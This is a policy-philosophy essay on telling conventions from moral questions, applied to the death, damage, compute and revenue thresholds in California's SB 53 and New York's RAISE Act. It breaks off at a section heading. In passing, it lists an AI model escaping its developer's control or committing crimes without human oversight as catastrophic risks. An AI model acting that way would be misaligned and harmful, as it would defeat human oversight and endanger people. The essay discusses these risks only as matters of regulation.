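# Mistaking substantive moral questions for mere conventions in AI policy

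## What makes a rule a convention, and how a moral question can be mistaken for one

AI policy consists of the laws, company rules and research codes that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some policy questions have no right answer until people agree on one. Other questions concern how some people may treat others, and the people writing the rule cannot settle those by agreeing among themselves.

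A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem. People follow it because others do, and a different regularity could have taken its place. A substantive moral question concerns what people owe one another, and an answer does not become correct merely because a group adopts it. Rule-makers can mistake a substantive moral question for a convention, but they can also research a question as if it had an answer to discover when only agreement can settle it.

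Which side of the road to drive on is a convention. Drivers in Britain keep left and drivers in France keep right, and neither country has made a mistake. The economist John Kay attributes the difference between Britain and the United States to timing. Before 1750 there was too little traffic for the rule to matter much, but by 1850 industrialising countries needed one, and in the century between the United States was free to adopt a different rule from Britain's.

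A speed limit is only partly a convention, though it can look like nothing more because an authority picks the number. A limit of 30 miles an hour on a residential street could have been 29 or 32, and nobody could show that 30 is the correct figure. But if the limit were 70, more people would die. Lives depend on the keep-left rule too, but either side would work as long as all drivers used the same one, whereas the danger on a residential street depends on how fast the cars go. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of quicker journeys, and that is a moral decision even though the figure is partly arbitrary.

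### Lewis's definition

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who took an idea from David Hume and rebuilt it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose (*Convention*, 1969). Lewis began with the coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and can achieve this in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they use. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they do not. Their interests do not conflict, so their only problem is that each has to guess what the other will do.

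Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, quote the definition on which Lewis settled. It concerns a population whose members keep meeting the same situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if, in almost every instance:

1. Almost everyone conforms to it. Nearly all British drivers keep left.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all rank "everyone on the left" and "everyone on the right" far above a mixture.
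4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform as well. A British driver wants the tourist leaving the airport to keep left.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the existing one, would have had the same support if almost everyone had been following it instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge: people know it, know that the others know it, and so on upwards.

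The requirement of an alternative reflects the idea that conventions are arbitrary. The preference that one more person conform explains why conventions last without much policing, since a driver who switches to the other side of the road endangers himself first. A speed limit does not fit this second condition well, because a driver who is late for work may well want everyone else to keep to 30 while he does 45, so the limit needs cameras and fines.

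Later philosophers have loosened nearly every clause. Margaret Gilbert objected that a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few of them still do it. Tyler Burge's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is more relevant to the reverse error. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that their language is the only possible one, even though it is a convention. People can follow a convention without suspecting that there was ever an alternative, and they might well look for a reason why things had to be as they are.

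### What norms do that conventions do not

Lewis thought that every convention is also a norm, meaning a rule that people accept and enforce. Others expect you to conform and think worse of you if you don't. Southwood and Eriksson disagree. They describe a group of friends who have lunch together at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon, though another inn or 12:30 would have done as well. This is a convention, but none of the friends regards it as binding. They all had moralising parents and loathe obligations so much that if any of them felt required to turn up, the pleasure would vanish and the lunches would stop.

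Conversely, a norm can exist without a convention, because people may not behave as the norm requires. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that in Moldova people generally accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and very often do it themselves. People also need not want what a norm requires. Every Australian might secretly long for nude beaches and still accept that one must keep one's swimming costume on.

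Southwood and Eriksson attribute these differences to function. Conventions help people coordinate, which mostly means being able to predict one another. Norms make people accountable by giving them a recognised right to demand things of each other. That right matters most where interests clash. When someone leaves unwashed coffee cups in an office kitchen, he saves himself trouble and another person has to put up with the mess. They don't have a coordination problem, but a norm gives the second person standing to complain.

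In policy, if a rule is meant to let one party hold another to account, the fact that everybody follows an established practice is a weak reason to keep it, because that practice may be exactly what the weaker party objects to. But showing that a rule is a norm rather than a convention does not show that it is a good rule. A norm in this sense is only a rule that a group accepts, and Southwood and Eriksson note that groups have accepted racist and plainly stupid norms.

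### The moral/conventional distinction

The line between what is wrong and what merely "isn't done" is harder to draw than it seems. Even children grasp the distinction, and psychologists have run experiments on how people sort rules into the two kinds. W. A. Edmundson, writing in the legal review journal Jotwell in 2012, gives a typical example: rape would be wrong however common it became, whereas a guest who passes the port to the right at an Oxford dinner has only broken a custom.

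Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011) rejects two familiar accounts of how moral judgements differ from conventional ones. The first is that they differ in form, because moral judgements are universal or unconditional and conventional ones are not. But a stickler for etiquette can state a rule about cutlery as universally and unconditionally as a rule against killing. The second is that they differ in content, with moral judgements being about something like respect for persons and conventional ones about something like tradition or appearances. According to Edmundson, Southwood replies that a judgement can have the right content but rest on the wrong support. For example, someone may think it wrong to humiliate a guest purely because hosts in his town do not do that.

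Southwood therefore looks at a judgement's grounds, meaning the justification that the person making it has in mind or would offer if pressed. A conventional judgement rests at least partly on a social practice, while a moral judgement does so only where the practice merely creates the circumstances in which some moral principle applies.

Southwood's distinction is useful for assessing a defence of a rule. If the people affected ask whether a rule wrongs them and the rule-makers answer only that everyone in the industry does the same, that answer is a conventional ground for a moral conclusion. But Southwood classifies judgements by what the judge has in mind, and Edmundson reasonably questions whether that is the distinction people started with. An official may sincerely regard a question as one of custom and be wrong, and catching that mistake requires some way of examining the rule itself.

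### If all morality is conventional

Some philosophers would reject the distinction between conventions and substantive moral questions. Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, held that all of morality consists of conventions, which people reach by continual tacit bargaining. His model was Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Each would prefer a different rate, and each keeps adjusting until they settle on one somewhere in between. Harman thought that people of unequal power and resources similarly compromise on how much weight to give helping others relative to not harming them.

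If Harman is right, critics of a rule cannot appeal to a moral truth that holds regardless of what people have agreed to. Two societies that reached different bargains may simply have different moralities.

The first error is still possible on this view, though in a reduced form. Harman denied that an arrangement is just whenever it fits the principles its own society accepts. People can judge another society's institutions by their own principles, and can use some of their principles to criticise others they hold. On Harman's view, morality comes from society-wide bargaining. A company or agency does not carry out that bargaining by adopting a rule, and the rule may violate principles that its own staff and customers hold. The bargaining can also favour some parties over others. Nobody in Britain is worse off because the country drives on the left, but when strong and weak parties compromise,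 the weak would have gained from a different compromise. So even a philosopher who thinks all morality is convention has reason to treat the two traffic rules differently.

Other conventionalists treat less of morality as invented. Nieswandt (2018), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, argues that people can invent a practice without inventing what justifies it. For example, promising is a human invention, and its rules vary. But Nieswandt thinks people need some such practice to live well because of human nature, not because a society agreed that they do.

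### Three classes of rule and a test

For the purpose of judging policies, rules and the questions behind them fall into three classes.

A rule is a pure convention if its content could change completely without leaving anyone worse off once everybody had changed. Examples are which side of the road people drive on and what time Imelda's Inn serves lunch.

A conventional cutoff with a real stake is an exact line, such as a number or a date, that someone could have drawn somewhat differently but that protects something that is not a matter of convention. The speed limit is an example. Nieswandt mentions a fairground ride closed to children under 1.35 metres, and imagines a $50,000 cap on donations to political parties, which exists so that the governed keep control of those who govern them. Moving the cap by a dollar would make no difference to that purpose, but it matters a great deal that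 there is a cap. Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, explains how such lines come about. Moral principles often rule out some options without determining a single best one among the rest, and people who need to coordinate then settle on one of the permitted options. Ferreira calls the result a limited convention, because the principles still constrain it.

In the remaining class, no part of the answer depends on agreement. The undated philosophical manuscript *All Together Now* gives the duties not to rape or murder as examples. People follow these norms and expect others to, but the existence of a social convention plays no part in justifying them. The manuscript classifies duties by their source, and it groups driving on the correct side of the road with paying taxes, as moral duties that a convention helps to specify. The three classes here sort rules by content instead,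 and in content the side of the road and the level of a tax differ greatly, because a different tax rate takes money from different people.

One way to help classify a rule is to apply the substitution test, which is to ask whether a different rule, equally well followed, would serve everyone affected about as well, and if not, who would lose. The words "equally well followed" exclude the harm caused by switching. Suddenly moving British traffic to the right would be catastrophic, but that wouldn't show that either side is better. The words "everyone affected" matter more, because they include people who had no part in choosing the rule. Young men who race cars at night may agree on which street to use, and any street would suit them, but their choice also affects the people sleeping there.

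A keep-right rule serves everyone as well as a keep-left rule, and a speed limit of 31 miles an hour serves people about as well as a limit of 30. But a limit of 60 helps hurried drivers and harms pedestrians, so the choice between 30 and 60 is not a matter of convention.

Cutoffs can lead people into both errors. Someone who notices that 30 is arbitrary may make the first error by concluding that the whole limit is arbitrary, and that no pedestrian could have a grievance about a higher one. Someone else may make the reverse error by commissioning study after study to establish whether the correct figure is 30 or 31. Research on stopping distances and injuries is well worth having because it shows how dangerous each range of speeds is, but it cannot pick out a single number.

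### Where the test gives no clean answer

Whether another rule would have worked about as well is a matter of degree, and several recent writers say the same of conventionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cailin O'Connor's argument that almost everything is at least a little conventional, though some outcomes were far more likely to emerge than others. A rule can also fail that test without raising a moral question. If hunters catch hares separately when hunting stag together would feed all of them better, their arrangement is worse than it could have been, but none of them has gained at another's expense.

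The case is harder when everyone needs a common rule but each possible rule favours somebody. Game theorists call the standard example the Battle of the Sexes. Two people, A and B, again want to dine together, but now A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

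Both people would rather meet at either restaurant than not meet. If they usually go to Luigi's, neither has any reason to go elsewhere alone, and the habit looks like a convention. Lewis's clause about roughly equal preferences would count against calling it one, but Southwood and Eriksson allow conventions in which people would rather have had a different solution. Under the substitution test, if the pair switched to Fabio's, A would lose one point and B would gain one, so the alternative does not serve everyone as well. Yet no amount of inquiry will show which restaurant is correct.

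The parties plainly should have a common rule so that they can coordinate, but which rule to have is a question of fairness, because the choice determines who bears the burden. The test identifies the loser under each option. It does not settle whether the loser has a just complaint, which may depend on what else the parties have given one another.

Sometimes the parties can share the disadvantage. If A and B each randomise separately, going to their own favourite two times in three, they treat each other equally but miss each other five times in nine, and each can expect only 2/3 of a point. If they toss one coin and both obey it, each can expect 1.5. But the need to coordinate doesn't favour the coin over always going to Luigi's, since they would meet either way. Only a concern for fairness does, and the party who prefers Luigi's may not feel that concern strongly if they already go there.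 Defending such a rule by saying "we had to agree on something" explains why they needed a rule, but not whether this one is fair.

### Why a convention can bind

None of this makes a convention optional. Southwood and Eriksson point out that once a country drives on the left, driving on the right becomes a different act, that of deliberately risking a collision. People had a duty not to risk one another's lives before there were any traffic conventions. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, calls this triggering, meaning that the convention changes the facts and an older duty then requires something new. People also make plans based on conventions, and someone who breaks one may harm those who relied on it.

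Philosophers disagree about whether triggering fully explains why conventions bind. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, argues that it doesn't, using the case of a family at a campsite who use their neighbours' barbecue while the neighbours are out, then put everything back exactly as it was. Nobody is worse off and nobody finds out. Valentini holds that the family still did something wrong, though not gravely, because they failed to respect the commitments of the people who uphold the local rules of property. On this account, a socially made rule binds as long as those commitments are genuine and morally permissible. Nieswandt, in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that another person's commitment creates such a duty, and asks why, if it did, it would do so only within a social convention. Lovett (2025) offers a different explanation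 in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*. Jumping the queue for a bus is wrong in London but not in Rome, where people don't queue. On this view, Londoners, like everyone, have a collective obligation to allocate scarce goods fairly, and each person does their share by keeping to the queue.

The barbecue example is a weak basis for a theory, and intuitions about it will vary. But little in practical policy depends on it, because where a rule protects lives or livelihoods, triggering alone is usually enough to make breaking it wrong.

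Cutoffs also bind, even when the exact number is arbitrary. Suppose the imaginary $50,000 cap on party donations had been in force in the United States in 2016. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies, which gave $59,265,461 to the two main parties, would have had a duty not to give that much. On Nieswandt's account, the cap's purpose justifies having the rule, but the firm would breach it because of the size of the payment. Showing that this particular donation left the voters' control intact would be no defence. Similarly, a driver doing 45 in a 30 zone is still speeding even if the limit could just as well have been 32.

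Some conventions do lack all moral force, such as Monti's example of a convention of returning slaves to their owners. A person who knows where an escaped friend is hiding has a duty to keep quiet, and the convention makes silence more urgent because anyone else who found out would probably hand the friend over. The person may defy the convention because of what it demands, and could defy a statute for the same reason if it demanded the same thing.

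## Death counts, damage sums and computing cutoffs in frontier AI laws

California and New York both have laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the two states as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggles to agree on federal ones. Both laws address catastrophes and define them numerically, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also use numerical thresholds to determine which companies have to comply.

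These figures are conventional cutoffs, like the 30 on a speed limit sign. Somebody had to choose them, and slightly different ones would have worked. But the sentences that contain them also determine which deaths and losses count, and those choices are much harder to defend by saying that people merely needed to agree on something.

### How California's number changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and must tell the state about serious incidents, but they do not have to meet any particular safety standard.

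In July 2025 the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the bar was high because the bill was meant to capture only the most dire situations. The committee also cited an expert group convened by Newsom, which had advised lawmakers to focus on dangers beyond those already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines.

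Amendments of 5 September lowered the number to 50. They also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so only a single incident counts. Newsom signed that version on 29 September, and its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* gives the fullest account of the reasons. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had challenged Wiener about the figure at a hearing, saying that they both believed every life was sacred and that a hundred "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director later recalled, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked why particular lines had changed and who had changed them, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

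Bauer-Kahan's objection probably explains the lower number, though nobody has confirmed it. It is a strange argument for 50, because if every life is sacred, 50 deaths are too many as well. Another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The lower death count is understandably not on the list, since it widened the bill. The list doesn't specifically mention the loss of "scheme, or course of conduct" either, although one item says that various definitions were narrowed.

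### How New York came to match it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm" for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, the bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

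Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's wording, according to two anonymous sources cited in Lapowsky (2025), *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. City & State New York (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislative leaders won back some of what her version had removed. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

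The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* marks the two definitions as identical.

| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | RAISE, June 2025 | Both laws now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
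| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Harm counted across | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No limit stated | One incident |
| Lost value of shares | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as the answer to that complaint. Her other reason was uniformity. In a statement reported by Global Relay, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change because companies operating across state lines would have a better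 idea of what to expect.

A shared definition lets a company that releases one model in both states assess it once. Matching laws may also be easier to defend politically, and Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. But different definitions would not have conflicted the way drivers on different sides of the road do. If New York had kept its threshold of 100 and California had 50, a developer could have planned for 50 and satisfied both. The states still have different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and a company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one.

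Wanting the laws to match also doesn't settle whose wording to use. Like the couple choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's, the states are better off with any shared choice than none, but each choice favours somebody. California had already enacted its law by the time Hochul acted, so copying it was the easy way to get agreement. That explains why New York adopted California's definition, but it doesn't show that the definition counts the right harms.

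### Why a law needs a sharp line

A legislature could write "mass casualties" instead of choosing a number. Each developer would then decide for itself whether thirty deaths qualified, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it wrong. The advantage of a vague standard is that nobody can plan to stay just below it. But before a developer trains or releases a model, it has to know what it must assess, and an exact number makes that clear. Companies that set age limits for chatbots choose exact ages for much the same reason.

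When a law has to draw a line, its exact position will look arbitrary, as Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted in his dissent in the tax case *Louisville Gas & Electric v. Coleman* (1928). Night differs from day, he observed, but there is no logical way to fix the minute at which one becomes the other. He thought judges should accept the legislature's line unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark". On this view, there is a range of defensible lines and there are reasons to reject any line outside it, which resembles Ferreira's account of limited conventions.

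Such reasons exist for death counts. A threshold of 10,000 would leave out an attack as deadly as the one on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. A threshold of one would duplicate ordinary safety law, and reports about rare, enormous dangers would get lost among reports about common ones. But the choice between 50 and 60 is arbitrary. Even the move from 100 to 50 probably changes little in practice, because a model that could help someone kill 60 people with a pathogen could probably help them kill 600.

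The best-known precedent is the 14-day limit on research with human embryos. In 1984 a British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. The committee conceded that there was no single biological stage at which research became wrong, but it still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

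The committee had a reason for choosing a limit in this range. At about 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of where the body will form. Around then an embryo also loses the ability to split into twins, so it can develop into at most one individual. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. A limit of 13, 14 or 17 days would have been defensible. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, so they would not have seen any choice of limit as a mere detail.

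For decades the limit barely affected research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 and 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed the same in 2024. Both argue that the third and fourth weeks, when organs begin to form and many developmental disorders originate, are almost impossible to study any other way. After about 28 days, researchers can use tissue from terminated pregnancies.

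This may be a good case, but moving the limit to 28 days would be more than a small adjustment to an arbitrary number. It would permit research well after the primitive streak has appeared, so supporters have to argue that the streak matters less than the Warnock committee supposed, or that the benefits outweigh it. By contrast, Warnock's reasoning would support a limit of 15 days about as well as one of 14. Whether changing a cutoff is a matter of convention depends on whether the reasons for the old line support the new one equally well.

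### Arbitrary lines and matters of principle

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked in *Law's Empire* (1986) why some arbitrary divisions seem acceptable and others do not. Few people object when a city bans parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days, or allows shops in one district and forbids them in the next. But suppose a legislature divided over abortion made it a crime only for women born in even years. Almost everyone would find the law appalling, even though each side would get its way about half the time, which sounds fair.

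Dworkin called such laws checkerboard statutes. He held that legislators may bargain over which principle to adopt, but must then apply it consistently where people's rights are at stake. He saw that justice alone does not explain why, since someone who believes that every abortion is a grave wrong should prefer a law that prevents half of them to a law that prevents none. He argued instead that a state must act on a coherent set of principles, a requirement he called integrity. Readers who don't accept integrity as a separate value may think half a protection better than none. A senator who offers a weaker bill after the governor has vetoed a stronger one faces much the same choice between partial protection and none.

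The committee could connect the 14-day limit to a fact about embryos, so the rule is not a checkerboard in the way that a rule allowing research only on embryos created on weekdays would be.

Dworkin's objection does not defeat the figure of 50 in SB 53 either. If California compensated families only when more than 50 people died together, it would treat equal claims unequally for no reason that the families could accept. But the law pays no compensation, and its duties add to those in other laws, so ordinary negligence and homicide law still protects the victims of smaller incidents. The number determines when developers owe the public extra information, and it does not mean that 50 deaths are acceptable. Neither state sets a figure for the separate question of how probable a catastrophe may be before a developer must hold a model back.

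### Twenty incidents with 50 deaths each

The rule about single incidents is harder to justify. Suppose twenty people who have never met each use a frontier model's expert help to make a chemical weapon, and each kills 50 people. Together they kill a thousand people, but no incident meets the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths, which a single attack that killed 51 would meet. A developer who foresaw this pattern of separate attacks would have no duty to cover it in its published plan, because it would not count as a "catastrophic risk".

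The developer might not have to report the attacks either. SB 53 requires a report about even a single death if the developer lost control of the model, or if someone gained unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Neither condition covers people who simply used the model as customers.

California's July draft would have covered the twenty attacks if one gang had carried them all out, because they would have formed a single scheme, but not if twenty strangers had acted separately. New York's original bill had no such limit, and on a natural reading all thousand deaths would have counted together. Lowering New York's threshold from 100 to 50 made its law stricter for one attack with 60 victims, but not for every case. Three attacks with 40 victims each would have passed the old threshold with a total of 120, but they now count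 as three separate incidents, each below the new one.

Counting deaths by incident is reasonable because a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to correct anything, whereas a series of smaller ones gives courts, insurers and the developer a chance to respond after the first. A weaker argument is that counting all deaths together would penalise widely used models. If a model with a billion users contributed to one death a year for every ten million of them, the total would be 100, and every widely used model would count as catastrophic. But the original RAISE Act counted only deaths from weapons of mass destruction or from an AI model acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a person.

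The argument from suddenness states a principle, but the enacted wording fits it badly. Twenty attacks in one week would leave no more time for correction than one large attack. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" came closer to the principle, and no public explanation exists for removing it. The law does not define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated week of attacks as a single incident. Under the substitution test, though, a version that counted connected attacks together would not serve everyone equally well, because developers would have more to assess and people exposed to repeated smaller attacks would gain protection they now lack.

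The definition also excludes some kinds of harm, whatever their size. A risk counts only if a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analyses of the bill, described job losses, biased systems, concentrated markets and mass persuasion as risks of frontier models. Under the law, these can count as catastrophic risks only if they come about in one of the listed ways.

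Legislators can reasonably defend a narrow law by saying that one statute need not deal with everything, and that bias and unemployment call for different remedies from bioweapons. But people who bear diffuse harms then depend on other laws for protection, and a company cannot fairly cite its compliance with SB 53 as evidence that its models do no large-scale damage.

### Lives beside property

One billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million per person. American regulators use a comparable figure, the value of a statistical life, to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses that value for analyses in 2024 dollars, and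 other agencies set their own.

The enacted ratio of $20 million a person is nearly one and a half times the department's value of $13.7 million a life. At the department's value, $1 billion corresponds to about 73 deaths. The July draft used 100 people, which put the ratio at $10 million, below the department's value. The increase from $10 million to $20 million doesn't show that California doubled the dollar value it places on a life in September 2025.

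That conclusion doesn't follow, because the law joins the two conditions with "or". Each is enough by itself to make a risk catastrophic, and nothing in the law allows one to make up for a shortfall in the other. A law with a real exchange rate would add them together, for instance by covering any incident in which

deaths ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion > 1.

Under that formula, an incident with 30 deaths and $600 million in damage would score 1.2 and count, but under SB 53 it meets neither condition. A legislator can think that 51 deaths are far worse than the loss of $1 billion and still want companies to plan for both.

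SB 53 also counts 51 serious injuries the same as 51 deaths, although the Department of Transportation values a serious injury at roughly a tenth of a life. Nobody would treat the two as equal if they were pricing harms. The law separates events that need special attention from those that do not, without ranking the events within each group.

A similar mistake appears in the San Francisco Public Press, where the maximum fine of $1 million is divided by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. The fine is for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking the company's own safety plan, not for killing people. The critics' point that $1 million is very little to companies of this size doesn't depend on this calculation.

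Counting property damage alongside deaths is a substantive choice, even without an exchange rate between them. The legislature could have left property out, or set its threshold at $100 million or $50 billion, and different people would have gained and lost. The law treats the loss of one company's billion-dollar data centre the same as the loss of $10,000 in savings by each of a hundred thousand families.

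It excludes losses from a fall in share prices, which the committee listed among the changes made in response to opponents. One sensible argument for the exclusion is that it avoids counting the same damage twice. If an AI-run cyberattack destroys a $1 billion factory, the owner's shares may also fall by $1 billion. Share prices also rise and fall by billions for reasons unrelated to lasting harm. But an attack could wreck confidence in a company without destroying much property, and pensioners who held its shares would be poorer. Under the exclusion, their loss doesn't count towards a catastrophe. Even if two states agree on that wording, their agreement doesn't give those pensioners a reason for it.

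### Compute and revenue

Separate cutoffs decide which companies the laws cover. A model falls under a rule if the computation used to train it exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. In both states the threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, as its default criterion for a model that poses systemic risk.

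Legislators use training computation, which is harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous ability because a developer can calculate it before training begins and outsiders have some chance of checking it. Newsom's expert group thought such thresholds work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that may deserve a closer look. Nobody could show that 10^26 operations is a more correct cutoff than 1.1 × 10^26.

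Europe and California can keep computing thresholds that differ by a factor of ten without conflict, but models between the two thresholds get extra scrutiny in only one place. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more companies whose models are harmless. Researchers can estimate how many mistakes of each kind a threshold will produce, but how to weigh missed dangers against unnecessary burdens is a question about what developers owe to the people their models might harm.

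A fixed compute threshold also exempts more capable models over time, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. New York's original bill partly addressed this by covering models made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended law has no such provision, so a distilled model could have much of a covered model's ability and still be exempt because its own training used less than 10^26 operations.

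The legislature expected the computing cutoff to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. That omission is sensible, since engineers can report how much computation a dangerous model now needs but have no special authority over whose deaths should count. However, it leaves California with no scheduled review of the single-incident rule. New York's new AI office must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

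The revenue threshold changed more than any other number. The July draft relied on compute alone. To avoid burdening start-ups, the committee then added a requirement that a large developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure the AI company Anthropic had recently mentioned in its own proposal. By September the threshold was $500 million, and the only reason on record is a general one, to meet opponents' concerns.

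A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have had every duty in the law under a $100 million revenue threshold. Under the increased threshold of $500 million, it still has to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a safety plan or publish its risk assessments. The section on fines mentions only large developers, so this developer can't be fined under that section for breaching its remaining duties.

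It is unclear how many companies this affects. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about the $100 million version, counted only OpenAI and xAI as known to meet both tests. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies under the final law, adding Anthropic, Google and Meta. Raising the revenue threshold can't have added companies, and Google and Meta were far above either figure, so the two counts probably differ over which companies had passed the compute threshold. The increase may have exempted few companies, if any, in 2025, and it matters more for future developers.

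A revenue threshold is meant to be fair to small companies that can't afford compliance staff, but it could also exempt a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money on a powerful model before selling anything. New York's original test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models, which is a closer measure of how capable its models are. Lapowsky pointed out that the switch to revenue exempts developers with powerful models and few sales. A revenue threshold of $510 million would have served everyone about as well as one of $500 million, but choosing $500 million over $100 million, or sales over spending, shifts risk from some companies to the public.

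### A wait of 60 to 90 days

A cutoff can also be a number of days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for frontier developers that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One argument for this wait is that a flaw in a model that does AI research could affect its successors before anyone finds it.

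The difference between 74 and 75 days is morally unimportant, but the length of a waiting period has to suit its purpose. If outside testers need two months to examine a model properly, a one-week wait would be a formality and 60 days might just be enough. Evidence about how long testing takes can therefore narrow the range of suitable lengths.

A law would also have to define "much stronger" model, and that definition may matter more than the number of days a company must wait. If a company can spread one large improvement across several models, none much stronger than the last, it may never have to wait.

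Agreement among companies would not be enough to maintain a waiting period, because a developer might want to be the only one that didn't wait. Like a speed limit, the rule would need enforcement, in this case through inspectors and penalties. A legislature that adopted it would also have to decide how much delay to useful research to accept for a better chance of catching a dangerous flaw.

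## How likely a catastrophe companies and regulators will accept

The frontier AI laws in California and New York leave it to developers to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before they withhold a model.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept, such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people". AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the definition quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human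 help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026. The definition describes what a model can do, but gives no probability that somebody will cause a disaster with the model and no limit on that probability once safeguards are in place.

### How a capability threshold can hide a risk tolerance

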